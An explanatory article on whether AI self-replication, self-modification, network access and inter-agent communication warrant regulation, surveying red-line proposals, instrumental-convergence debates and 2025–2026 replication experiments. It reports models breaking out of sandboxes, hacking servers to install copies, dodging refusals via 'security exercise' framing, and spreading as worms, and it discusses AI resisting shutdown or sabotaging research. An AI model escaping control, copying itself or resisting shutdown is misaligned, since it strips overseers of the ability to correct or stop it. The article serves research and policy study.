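# Which AI capabilities warrant special regulatory attention: self-modification, network access and communication between systems

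## What are these capabilities, and who first proposed regulating them?

Most rules for artificial intelligence cover how people use it, such as when a bank scores loan applicants or a police force scans faces. A smaller number of proposals cover what the systems themselves can do. Researchers, company executives and, more recently, heads of government have argued that an AI system becomes much harder to correct once it can copy or improve itself, act across online services, or exchange information and abilities with other AI systems. They worry about loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the system. The idea behind these proposals is about sixty years old, but calls for governments to turn it into binding rules are much more recent.

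### Models, agents and where they run

A model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data rather than write rule by rule. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which determine how strongly the parts of the network influence one another. Anyone with this file and enough hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the leading American companies mostly keep those of their best models secret.

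On its own, a model takes in text or images and returns an answer. An agent is a model plus software that lets it take many steps towards a goal with little human input. The software carries out each action the model specifies, such as opening a page or running a command, then returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. An agent instructed to find and fix a fault in a program can therefore run for hours.

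Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the system from other machines and the internet, but sandboxes sometimes fail. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both announced in 2026 that models of theirs had broken out of testing environments. Developers may also use a model inside the company, whether or not they release it publicly, which is called internal deployment. A new model can work on the company's own code well before any customer tries it, and a rule that takes effect on the day of release doesn't cover that period.

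### Capability, propensity and affordance

A seventeen-year-old who has just passed her driving test can drive, which is a capability. She may like to drive fast, which is a propensity. Her parents may leave the car keys on the table, which gives her an affordance. A crash at twice the speed limit would require all three. Her parents learn about each in a different way. The examiner has vouched for her skill, and they can see whether the keys are on the table. Her habits are harder to judge, because she will probably drive more carefully with a parent in the car.

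An AI system's capability is what it can do if it tries or is told to, and testers look for it by giving the instruction and seeing whether the system succeeds. A propensity is what the system tends to do when it has the choice, so testers set up a task in which nobody has asked for the behaviour and watch for it. An affordance is what the system's setting lets it reach, such as tools, accounts, computing power and other AI systems. Testers identify affordances mostly by reading the configuration.

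Unlike the driver, who cannot get car keys by driving well, an AI system that is good at finding flaws in software can sometimes obtain access that nobody gave it. A strong enough capability can therefore widen a system's affordances, and a list of what the operator has permitted may understate what the system can reach.

### What "self-modification" covers

People use this word for three things that differ a good deal in what they require and in what they leave behind.

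One of these capabilities is self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The copy has the same weights and faults as the original, so it is no improvement, but it keeps running if the original is switched off. To replicate, a system needs access to its own weights and hardware to run them on.

An AI system may also change its own weights, code, memory or instructions. The term "self-modification" is clearest when reserved for this. An agent that writes a note to a file and reads it at the start of its next session has changed its own memory, which worries almost no one. An agent that retrains its own weights needs permission to overwrite them and a lot of computing power, and it may behave differently afterward. A law against self-modification that didn't distinguish the two would also ban agents from keeping to-do lists.

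The last is building a successor, where an AI system designs, trains and tests another AI system. This is automated AI research. The system doing the work may itself stay unchanged, including its weights. If the successor then builds a better successor, and so on, the resulting loop is called recursive self-improvement. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares it to a family tree in which people ask an AI to produce a better child, then ask the child to produce its own. Zittrain adds that one of the jobs handed down might be to refine what "better" means, in which case descendants a few generations on could look quite unlike the original system. He also takes this as a sign of how hard it would be to get such a loop going.

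### Network access and communication

Internet access is mostly an affordance, since it depends on whether someone gives an agent a browser, a password or a payment card. The same model can run in one product with no outside connection and in another with an email account and permission to spend money, so an inspector who examines only the model cannot tell what it will be able to reach. Capability matters less, but it affects how well the agent handles an unfamiliar website and whether it can get past a barrier.

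Communication between systems is harder to classify. It is partly an affordance too, because developers deliberately set up channels for products in which one agent divides up a job, assigns the parts to other agents and collects their results. But agents may also exchange messages when nobody has provided for it, and then propensity matters. Zittrain's example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The agents communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and in Zittrain's reading the exchanges appear to have changed how they operated. If that reading is right, a regulator cannot rely only on asking a developer which channels it has enabled.

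### From a thought experiment to a red line

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the founding argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was writing about machines that design successors, not machines that copy themselves. He proposed no rule, and the proviso about control is the closest the essay comes to one.

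In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where they endorsed 23 principles. Under one of them, systems designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Self-improvement and self-replication have been grouped together since. The principle has an obvious gap, because it covers only systems designed for these purposes and leaves out a general-purpose model that gains the ability by becoming good at programming.

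In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who was then running another, Inflection AI, also raised concerns about deliberate design. Asked about the next ten years in Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he said he would be concerned by an AI that people explicitly design to modify and optimise its own code, because this takes the human out of the loop. He worried mainly about how many people might be able to build one. He estimated that only about 20 organisations could train really powerful models at the time, but thought that if 200 million people could do so within a decade, one of them was bound to try it. Suleyman wanted more friction and more government oversight in general, but proposed no specific rule about self-modifying code.

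A proposal for an outright ban followed in March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, convened in Beijing. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins its list of prohibitions with autonomous replication or improvement. The ban covers any system that copies itself, improves itself or creates a new system of similar or greater ability, unless people approve and assist. The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or ability, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

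Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested a different limit in the same year. In Noema's *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, he expected agents belonging to different people to start solving problems together, and said some people believed the agents would develop their own language. Schmidt thought it might be time to pull the plug once agents communicate and act in ways that people do not understand: "That's the limit, in my view." He also said the people in his circle were not ready to talk to anybody about recursive self-improvement or interaction between agents, because they did not understand the threats.

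By then "red line" had become the usual term for a behaviour or capability that a rule forbids outright. In March 2025 a group of experts that included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell divided red lines into two kinds in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. The first kind forbids people to use AI in certain ways, and the second forbids AI systems to behave in certain ways, whoever asks them to. Self-replication and breaking into computer systems come first among the group's examples of the second kind, though the experts stressed that they were not recommending any of the examples as law. Their red line would forbid a system to copy itself, whereas the Beijing scientists had wanted no system to be able to, so a model that could copy itself but never did would cross only the scientists' line.

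Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It had more than 200 prominent signatories at the time and has since passed 300. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call does not commit its signatories to any particular red line, because the organisers, among them the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, wanted scientists and diplomats to negotiate the definitions. Self-replication is only one of about ten examples they offer. They chose the 2026 deadline partly because of forecasts, and cite experts whose median estimate was that AI systems would be able to replicate and spread on the internet by 2027.

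None of these lists of red lines, from Beijing to the UN, includes communication between AI systems among its examples. They mention network access only in the form of break-ins and cyberattacks. Copying and self-improvement have been continuously proposed as candidates for regulation. In this chronology, the case for singling out communication comes from a remark by Schmidt and, since the Hugging Face incident, from people such as Zittrain, who still calls it a wild card that has had less public attention.

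### Where the call stands in December 2026

The deadline is less than four weeks away, and nothing public suggests that governments will meet it. Short of a finished treaty, the organisers would have counted it as a next step if, by the end of the year, the General Assembly had taken up a resolution welcoming a set of red lines or a group of willing states had opened negotiations. Their workshops with diplomats and researchers did show some agreement, as the same six areas of risk kept coming up, including loss of control.

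Since the summer, governments have moved mostly towards testing and oversight. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The organisers had hoped it would end with a list of red lines. Secretary-General António Guterres asked there for worldwide controls, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. The second Dialogue is due in May 2027. In early September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and on independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported.

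The largest step came on 21 September, when twenty-two political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) ("frontier" models are the most advanced ones). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds (levels of measured ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin). The statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and does not mention copying or self-improvement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed.

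The campaigners welcomed this but thought it too little. Three days later, in CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they recalled the end-of-2026 deadline and asked governments to open negotiations at once. The Global Call had left open which red lines to draw, but they now wanted governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, with a common, independently verified threshold and safety requirements that cover internal deployment. Brakel (2026), replying to the leaders for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, made the same demand and added the word "immediately".

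A limit of that kind will need a definition of the phrase, which people have used in several ways. Suleyman used it for an AI that rewrites its own code. Schmidt meant a model that runs on its own and gets smarter by reasoning. Anthropic, as quoted in the Harvard Gazette, means a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". By that definition, a company whose AI does nearly all the research under light human direction does not yet have such a system.

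In November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris. This time the British prime minister and the US treasury secretary came, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The participants agreed on three priorities, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026): independent public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline would fall in late 2027, almost a year after the one the Global Call had set.

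## Why might they make an AI system hazardous?

People who want regulators to single out these capabilities mostly rely on one argument, though they seldom set it out in full. It has five steps:

1. Some advanced AI systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend, or will serve someone who means harm.
2. People can correct such failures today because a system sits in a known place, has known abilities, can reach little and acts alone.
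3. Copying, self-improvement, internet access and communication between systems each remove one of these conditions.
4. A failure may then be irreversible.
5. Developers do not bear the full cost of such a failure, so regulators should act.

The evidence for the steps is uneven, and some of them hold only in a weaker form.

### Unintended aims and hostile users

Developers train models by rewarding results they can measure, which may differ from the results they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simulated gardener that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can also produce a goal that matches the intended one only for a while. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were always scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting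 keys it did not need.

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that such failures scale up to disasters, partly because many of the examples involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, for sensible moral reasons. But this only shows that it is capable of recognising a monstrous plan. An answer in a chat window is weak evidence of the model's propensities, meaning what it would actually do as an agent, hours into a task with a score to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that a system might recognise what its designers really want and still follow the objective they gave it.

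Experiments give the worry some support. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of traits such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend). They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it, but with serious limits. They rated none of the studies highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The review covers only models up to mid-2025.

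Some people clearly mean harm, and some might even build a drive to survive into an AI system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, as well as well-meaning people who just want something more human-like to talk to. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) add ordinary malfunctions, which they expect to happen occasionally even if developers learn to give AI exactly the goals they intend. It therefore seems safe to say that advanced systems will sometimes do harmful things their developers did not want. This makes it important to be able to correct them, whether or not any system ever aims at catastrophe.

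### Why a system might copy or improve itself

A system may act to survive even if nobody has given it survival as a goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that such tendencies will appear in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. In his 2008 *AGI-08 Talk*, he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is turned off, so if it can foresee this, it will try to prevent anyone from turning it off. It will also try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources, because all of these would help it play more chess. Improving its own algorithms would help it in every later game.

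In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims because those aims help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The motive to copy itself follows quite directly. Bostrom reasons that because software can make exact duplicates of itself, an artificial agent need not value any particular machine it runs on, as long as something with the same goals carries on. A copy on another server would meet that condition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) stresses that a system need not "want" power or "fear" shutdown for this reasoning to apply.

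Thorstad argues that the thesis's conclusion does not follow from its premise, because an aim can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, let alone pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system might similarly have several aims that limit one another.

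Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis in 2021. In a toy version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. Turner's theorem generalises this by showing that, across all the ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, keeping more options open is the best choice at least as often as closing them off.

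Thorstad replies that training does not assign goals at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this is not a lucky accident just because there are many crimes he could have preferred. He also shows that the same counting can give the opposite result. If the off switch led to ten states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep, one of those states would have the highest reward in ten cases out of twelve, so most agents would switch themselves off.

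Other philosophers see more merit in the thesis but doubt how much it can predict. Dmitri Gallow, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave it more options later. He would give no better than even odds that it acts to promote its own survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the thesis has some truth but often cannot predict much unless one already knows the agent's goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the motive depends partly on the capability, and evidence from today's weaker systems may understate what stronger ones would do.

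Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to test for these tendencies, but it is a poor basis for predicting them. Anyone with an agent can also give it such a goal directly, for example by telling it to earn money and spend it on starting more copies of itself. Whether that works depends only on the agent's capabilities and access.

### Would a system avoid building its own rival?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts instrumental convergence but uses it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) to argue against the fear that AI will improve itself. He argues that if a more capable AI with different goals threatens people, it also threatens the AI that builds it. When he writes of AI "fearing" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did.

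Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips. It earned rewards by bending metal, so it may have learned to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward, which discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it wastes metal by the standard of the first system's goal, so the two now compete. Even exact copies would compete if each one's goal were to maximise the metal that it bends itself.

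Salib argues that whether a system chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing this risk, improving itself, and giving a successor the goals it chooses. He thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest, since ordinary filmgoers already do, and controlling a successor's goals is the hardest, since nobody has yet worked out how. If so, a system about as capable as a person would decline to improve itself until it could control its successor's goals. Progress would level off, "at least if AIs have their way", and people would have a chance to solve the control problem first.

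Parts of this fit older work. Omohundro expected a system to deliberate carefully before changing itself, because a subtle change in its goals could spoil everything it did afterwards. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats keeping one's own goals stable as much the same problem as building a successor that shares them. But a system may be less careful than Omohundro expected. In the theoretical model of *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an agent that optimises imperfectly can drift out of alignment exponentially fast as it modifies itself. Salib would count that risk as a reason for the agent to hold back, but an agent that fails to notice it is more dangerous than the careful optimiser Omohundro had in mind.

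Salib's argument also covers only systems that decide for themselves whether to improve, a large gap that he acknowledges. People who use AI to build better AI won't share its supposed reluctance, and he calls this a serious danger. Some improvements, such as running on more processors, also hardly affect a system's goals. Salib answers that better hardware might require building a semiconductor factory, which people would notice. But a system with a payment account could rent more computing power.

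Competition is another difficulty. One reply to *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, an online essay with a similar thesis, is that agents that improve themselves without such scruples can win, much as reckless companies may outpace cautious ones. Salib expects AI systems to coordinate better than companies do, for example by showing one another their code. He suggests that they could stop people from building better AI by corrupting research data, planting bugs or damaging hardware, which he presents as possibly good news for humanity. Yet even if he is right about the motive, a company whose AI secretly sabotages its research has lost control of that AI in a different way. The levelling-off he predicted has not happened, though this hardly tests his argument while people still decide whether to build the next model.

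### What keeps failures correctable today

Under the conditions in the second step, operators know where a system runs, so they can switch it off. Its abilities stay the same, so earlier test results still apply. Its limited reach keeps the damage small until someone notices, and because it acts alone, repairing it ends the problem.

These conditions described the first chatbots better than they describe today's agents. Models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox points out. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can locate or recall all the copies. Companies also connect agents to outside services and to one another. Most of this loss of control over where AI systems run and what they can reach comes from people's own decisions. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to continue it until society reaches what they call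 a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or can get, enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents of February and March 2026. It judged that they could not have sustained a large "rogue deployment" (agents running without a company's knowledge or permission) against a determined effort by the company to shut it down, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) attributes this largely to the models' incompetence at key parts of the job. METR also warned that the risk could grow rapidly, and the agents it studied are now about nine months old.

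### Four test cases

It helps to consider each capability with as little as possible of the others.

If a system improved itself until it surpassed every human scientist, but ran on one computer with no network connection and gave its answers on paper, earlier test results would no longer describe it. Its operators would still know where it was and could cut the power, so it could do harm only through the people who read its answers. Those people are a weak point. Stix and colleagues warn that very advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access, and Omohundro thought a capable enough system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Isolation therefore protects people less as the system's ability grows.

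An internet-connected thermostat can exchange data with servers worldwide, but it can't do anything sophisticated with that access. The danger comes from people who break into it and use it for their own purposes. If that happens, its owner can unplug it and the manufacturer can send out a fix.

A computer worm copies itself without any intelligence. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that entered other computers through flaws in their software. He had programmed it to install itself one time in seven even on machines that already reported having a copy, and the copies accumulated until thousands of computers slowed drastically. Morris had not intended this and could not stop the worm. But it exploited only a few flaws, which programmers could fix once they understood them. The worm also needed a network. On a disconnected machine it would have done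 little more than use up that machine's capacity, so copying takes a program out of its operator's reach only when the machine is connected to others.

Computer scientists had two chatbots communicate as early as 1972. One imitated a psychotherapist and the other a man with paranoia, and the only result was a transcript. Two modern chatbots could mislead each other or drift off topic, but if neither has tools, their conversation affects the world only when a person acts on it, and anyone can end it by closing a window.

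The third step is thus roughly right, but each of these cases leaves people with some workable way to intervene.

### Which combinations are worse than their parts

A system that can copy itself over a network is much more dangerous if it can also adapt. Morris had to choose his worm's methods of entry in advance. A system that can find new flaws by itself would keep spreading after defenders patched the old ones, and they would have to find every copy, because a single remaining copy could start again. If the copies also modify themselves, they will begin to differ, and a fix that works on one may fail on another. This combination is the most serious because it takes away people's last resort, switching the system off.

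Communication between agents can create a less obvious hazard by combining their access. Suppose an office has one agent that reads confidential files but cannot go online, and another that browses the web but cannot open the files. Each is reasonably safe as configured. If they can exchange messages, they can together publish the files, even though neither was given permission to do so. An inspector who checked each agent separately would find nothing wrong. The channel can also exist without anyone having set it up deliberately, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

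Communication also lets copies of a system help one another. If one copy finds a way past a filter, it can pass the method to a thousand others. In the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on international development, warns that agents could divide up tasks and amplify one another's errors at machine speed. Copies could also share the work of improving the next version, though how much this would speed up the research is disputed.

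### Is a system dangerous before anyone connects it?

Some people object to counting internet access as a hazardous capability. They argue that a system that would be dangerous with access is already dangerous without it, because someone may connect it, by mistake or on purpose, without changing the model.

A developer deciding how closely to guard a model's weights should assume that a thief would connect the model to every available network and tool. Testers should find out what a model can do with tools it does not yet have, since a capable model may obtain them without permission.

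Access still matters despite this objection. Rules on explosives cover dynamite and usually also require people to store detonators separately, to prevent accidents. Similarly, the risk from a model depends partly on the product it runs in. Access may also change the model, because an agent that developers train on the live internet can pick up skills it would not have learned in isolation. Stix and colleagues add that operators can restrict access and permissions today, whereas researchers do not yet understand well how capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control. They recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. A sensible regulator would therefore assess both what the model could do if connected and what the product can already reach.

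### Could people recover?

Experts disagree on whether loss of control is permanent by definition. Stix and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that it is, while in the International AI Safety Report the term means that people have no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control has a permanent outcome, such as human extinction. The case for regulation doesn't require a strict loss of control, since governments already regulate many things to prevent disasters that a country would survive.

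Recovery could still be very expensive. Vox suggests that stopping a rogue AI that had spread across many servers might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three options: such a shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics over a wide area, and specialised AI tools.

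*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper's optimistic view that practical safeguards could protect critical American infrastructure even from a superintelligent attacker. The disagreement is partly about what counts as recovery. Removing every copy of a program may be impossible, but people can live with old worms because the machines that matter are no longer vulnerable to them. If the attacker kept improving, though, defenders would have to improve at least as fast for as long as any copy survived. "May be irreversible" is therefore a fair description of the worst combinations of capabilities, but an exaggeration for any one of the four on its own.

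### Who bears the cost

Developers have some reason to be careful, because a company that loses control of its own system will suffer for it. But they don't have enough reason, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to everyone is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. If a precaution costs $500 million and removes the risk, it is worth buying for society as a whole but not for the company. Competition makes this worse, since a company that pays for the precaution may fall behind one that does not. Ohemeng-Boamah complains that governments and companies are in effect asking the rest of the world to bear the risks of their race.

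This is a good argument for some government action, but it does not by itself show that governments should regulate these four capabilities. Salib warns that rules against unlikely scenarios waste effort and draw attention away from more likely dangers. Thorstad thinks the level of political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that nobody has supplied one yet. A government could also make developers liable for the harm they cause, or make them buy insurance, without a special rule for any capability. But Ohemeng-Boamah points out that responsibility becomes harder to trace once a system rewrites code or assigns tasks to others. Liability also does little to deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for, so governments would have to require precautions against damage on that scale beforehand.

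## Can AI systems copy themselves?

Some AI systems can copy themselves if a person tells them to and the machines around them are poorly defended. In tests during 2026, models broke into another computer, installed a working copy of a model there and had the copy repeat the process. It is harder to know whether such copies would last outside a laboratory, because that depends on how fast people find and remove them, which none of these tests measured.

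### Four steps

To copy itself, a system has to obtain the model weights and computing power, install and run the copy, and keep it running when people try to stop it.

To copy itself, a model first needs its own weights, which are harder to obtain for a closed model than for an open-weight one. When a customer uses Claude or GPT, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the customer's software only exchanges text with them. The model cannot read its weights through that exchange, so it would have to break into the servers and take a very large file. An open-weight model does not need to do this, because its developer has already published the weights.

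A closed model could in principle avoid the theft of its weights file by training a replacement. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this by training a "child" model on its parent's output. He used one of the smallest language models available, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file). Training the child still took billions of words and word fragments and days of processor time, and the child gained only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models cannot yet reproduce this way with realistic resources, whereas copying the file is easy and exact.

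An agent can also copy itself without copying the model it uses. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, points out that agents like OpenClaw consist of a few text files and a freely available program that sends questions to a model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent only has to copy the text files, but it depends on the company that runs the model, which can close the account.

The second step is fairly cheap for anyone with a payment card. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used open-weight models that run on one or two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which rent for $1 to $8 an hour. An agent without money would have to earn or steal some, or take over someone else's machine.

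### Testing the steps separately

The first experiments to attract wide attention gave models direct access to a machine, so they did not have to break in. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told one open-weight model from Meta and one from Alibaba to copy themselves. Over ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate, working copy 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. In one version, the model had to copy itself when it detected that someone was about to shut it down. In another, the copy had to make a further copy. The models also solved practical problems, for example by rebooting the system to clear an error. By early 2025, then, freely available models could already copy themselves when given access to a machine.

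The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the steps of self-copying separately. Its 2025 RepliBench tests score a model on obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, installing them on new hardware and staying in place. Where possible, the tests use simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families.

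This design is better at ruling the danger out than at confirming it. A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that can do them may still fail because errors accumulate over a long sequence. With a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time. AISI's measure of replication ability nevertheless rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, as Air and colleagues note, while OpenAI and Anthropic were downgrading replication in their own safety policies.

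### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research combined the steps by telling an agent to break into a neighbouring server and set up a working model there, along with its agent software. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

The open-weight models in the study copied their own weights. The closed models had no access to theirs, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The closed models' results therefore measure skill at breaking into systems and installing a model there, but don't show whether Claude or GPT could copy itself out of its developer's systems.

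| Model doing the copying | Runs without a refusal | Weights transferred | Copy worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run it attempted, and Opus 4.6 did so in all but one. Almost all the improvement between the two models, over three months, came from getting the copy to run. OpenAI's models also improved sharply. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 attempts, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its attempts. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a high-end home computer, matched that rate.

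These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Counting refusals as failures would lower Qwen's rate from 19% to 7%. Excluding them makes sense when measuring capability, because a refusal is evidence about propensity. Refusals are also weak protection in an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Air and colleagues found that they could often avoid refusals just by describing the task as a security exercise.

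The researchers also tested whether a copy could make copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and prepared three more servers, in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different weakness. After a single instruction, the agent copied itself to the second server, that copy copied itself to the third, and the next did the same to the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. This was one successful demonstration, so it gives little indication of how often such a chain would succeed. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though the targets also differed.

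All the targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally run, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. "They are testing in environments that are like soft jelly in many cases," said Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He still thought this was probably the first time a model had exploited flaws to copy itself onto a new server. Air and colleagues did not test what the main obstacle would be outside a laboratory, but they expect it to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable processor.

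### A whole network, and cheap devices

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm had to find targets and work out how to infect each one, using an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, and its copies made further copies for up to seven generations.

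Most machines do not have a powerful processor, so the worm installed the model only on those with a suitable GPU, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those machines. The worm also used security notices it read during the run to break into machines through three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

Guan and colleagues seeded the network with common weaknesses and deliberately did nothing to help the worm hide. Ordinary defences also still work against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists patching, dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines. But each network's owner has to take these steps. No AI company could stop the worm by refusing to serve it, because it runs on stolen hardware with public weights.

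In October 2026, Anthropic researchers found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They also ran a model of about 25 billion parameters across 15 linked off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. The hardware for one copy cost a little over $800, but a worm would run on boxes that other people had already bought.

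Models of this size can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the full sequence in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and thought small replicators could follow soon after.

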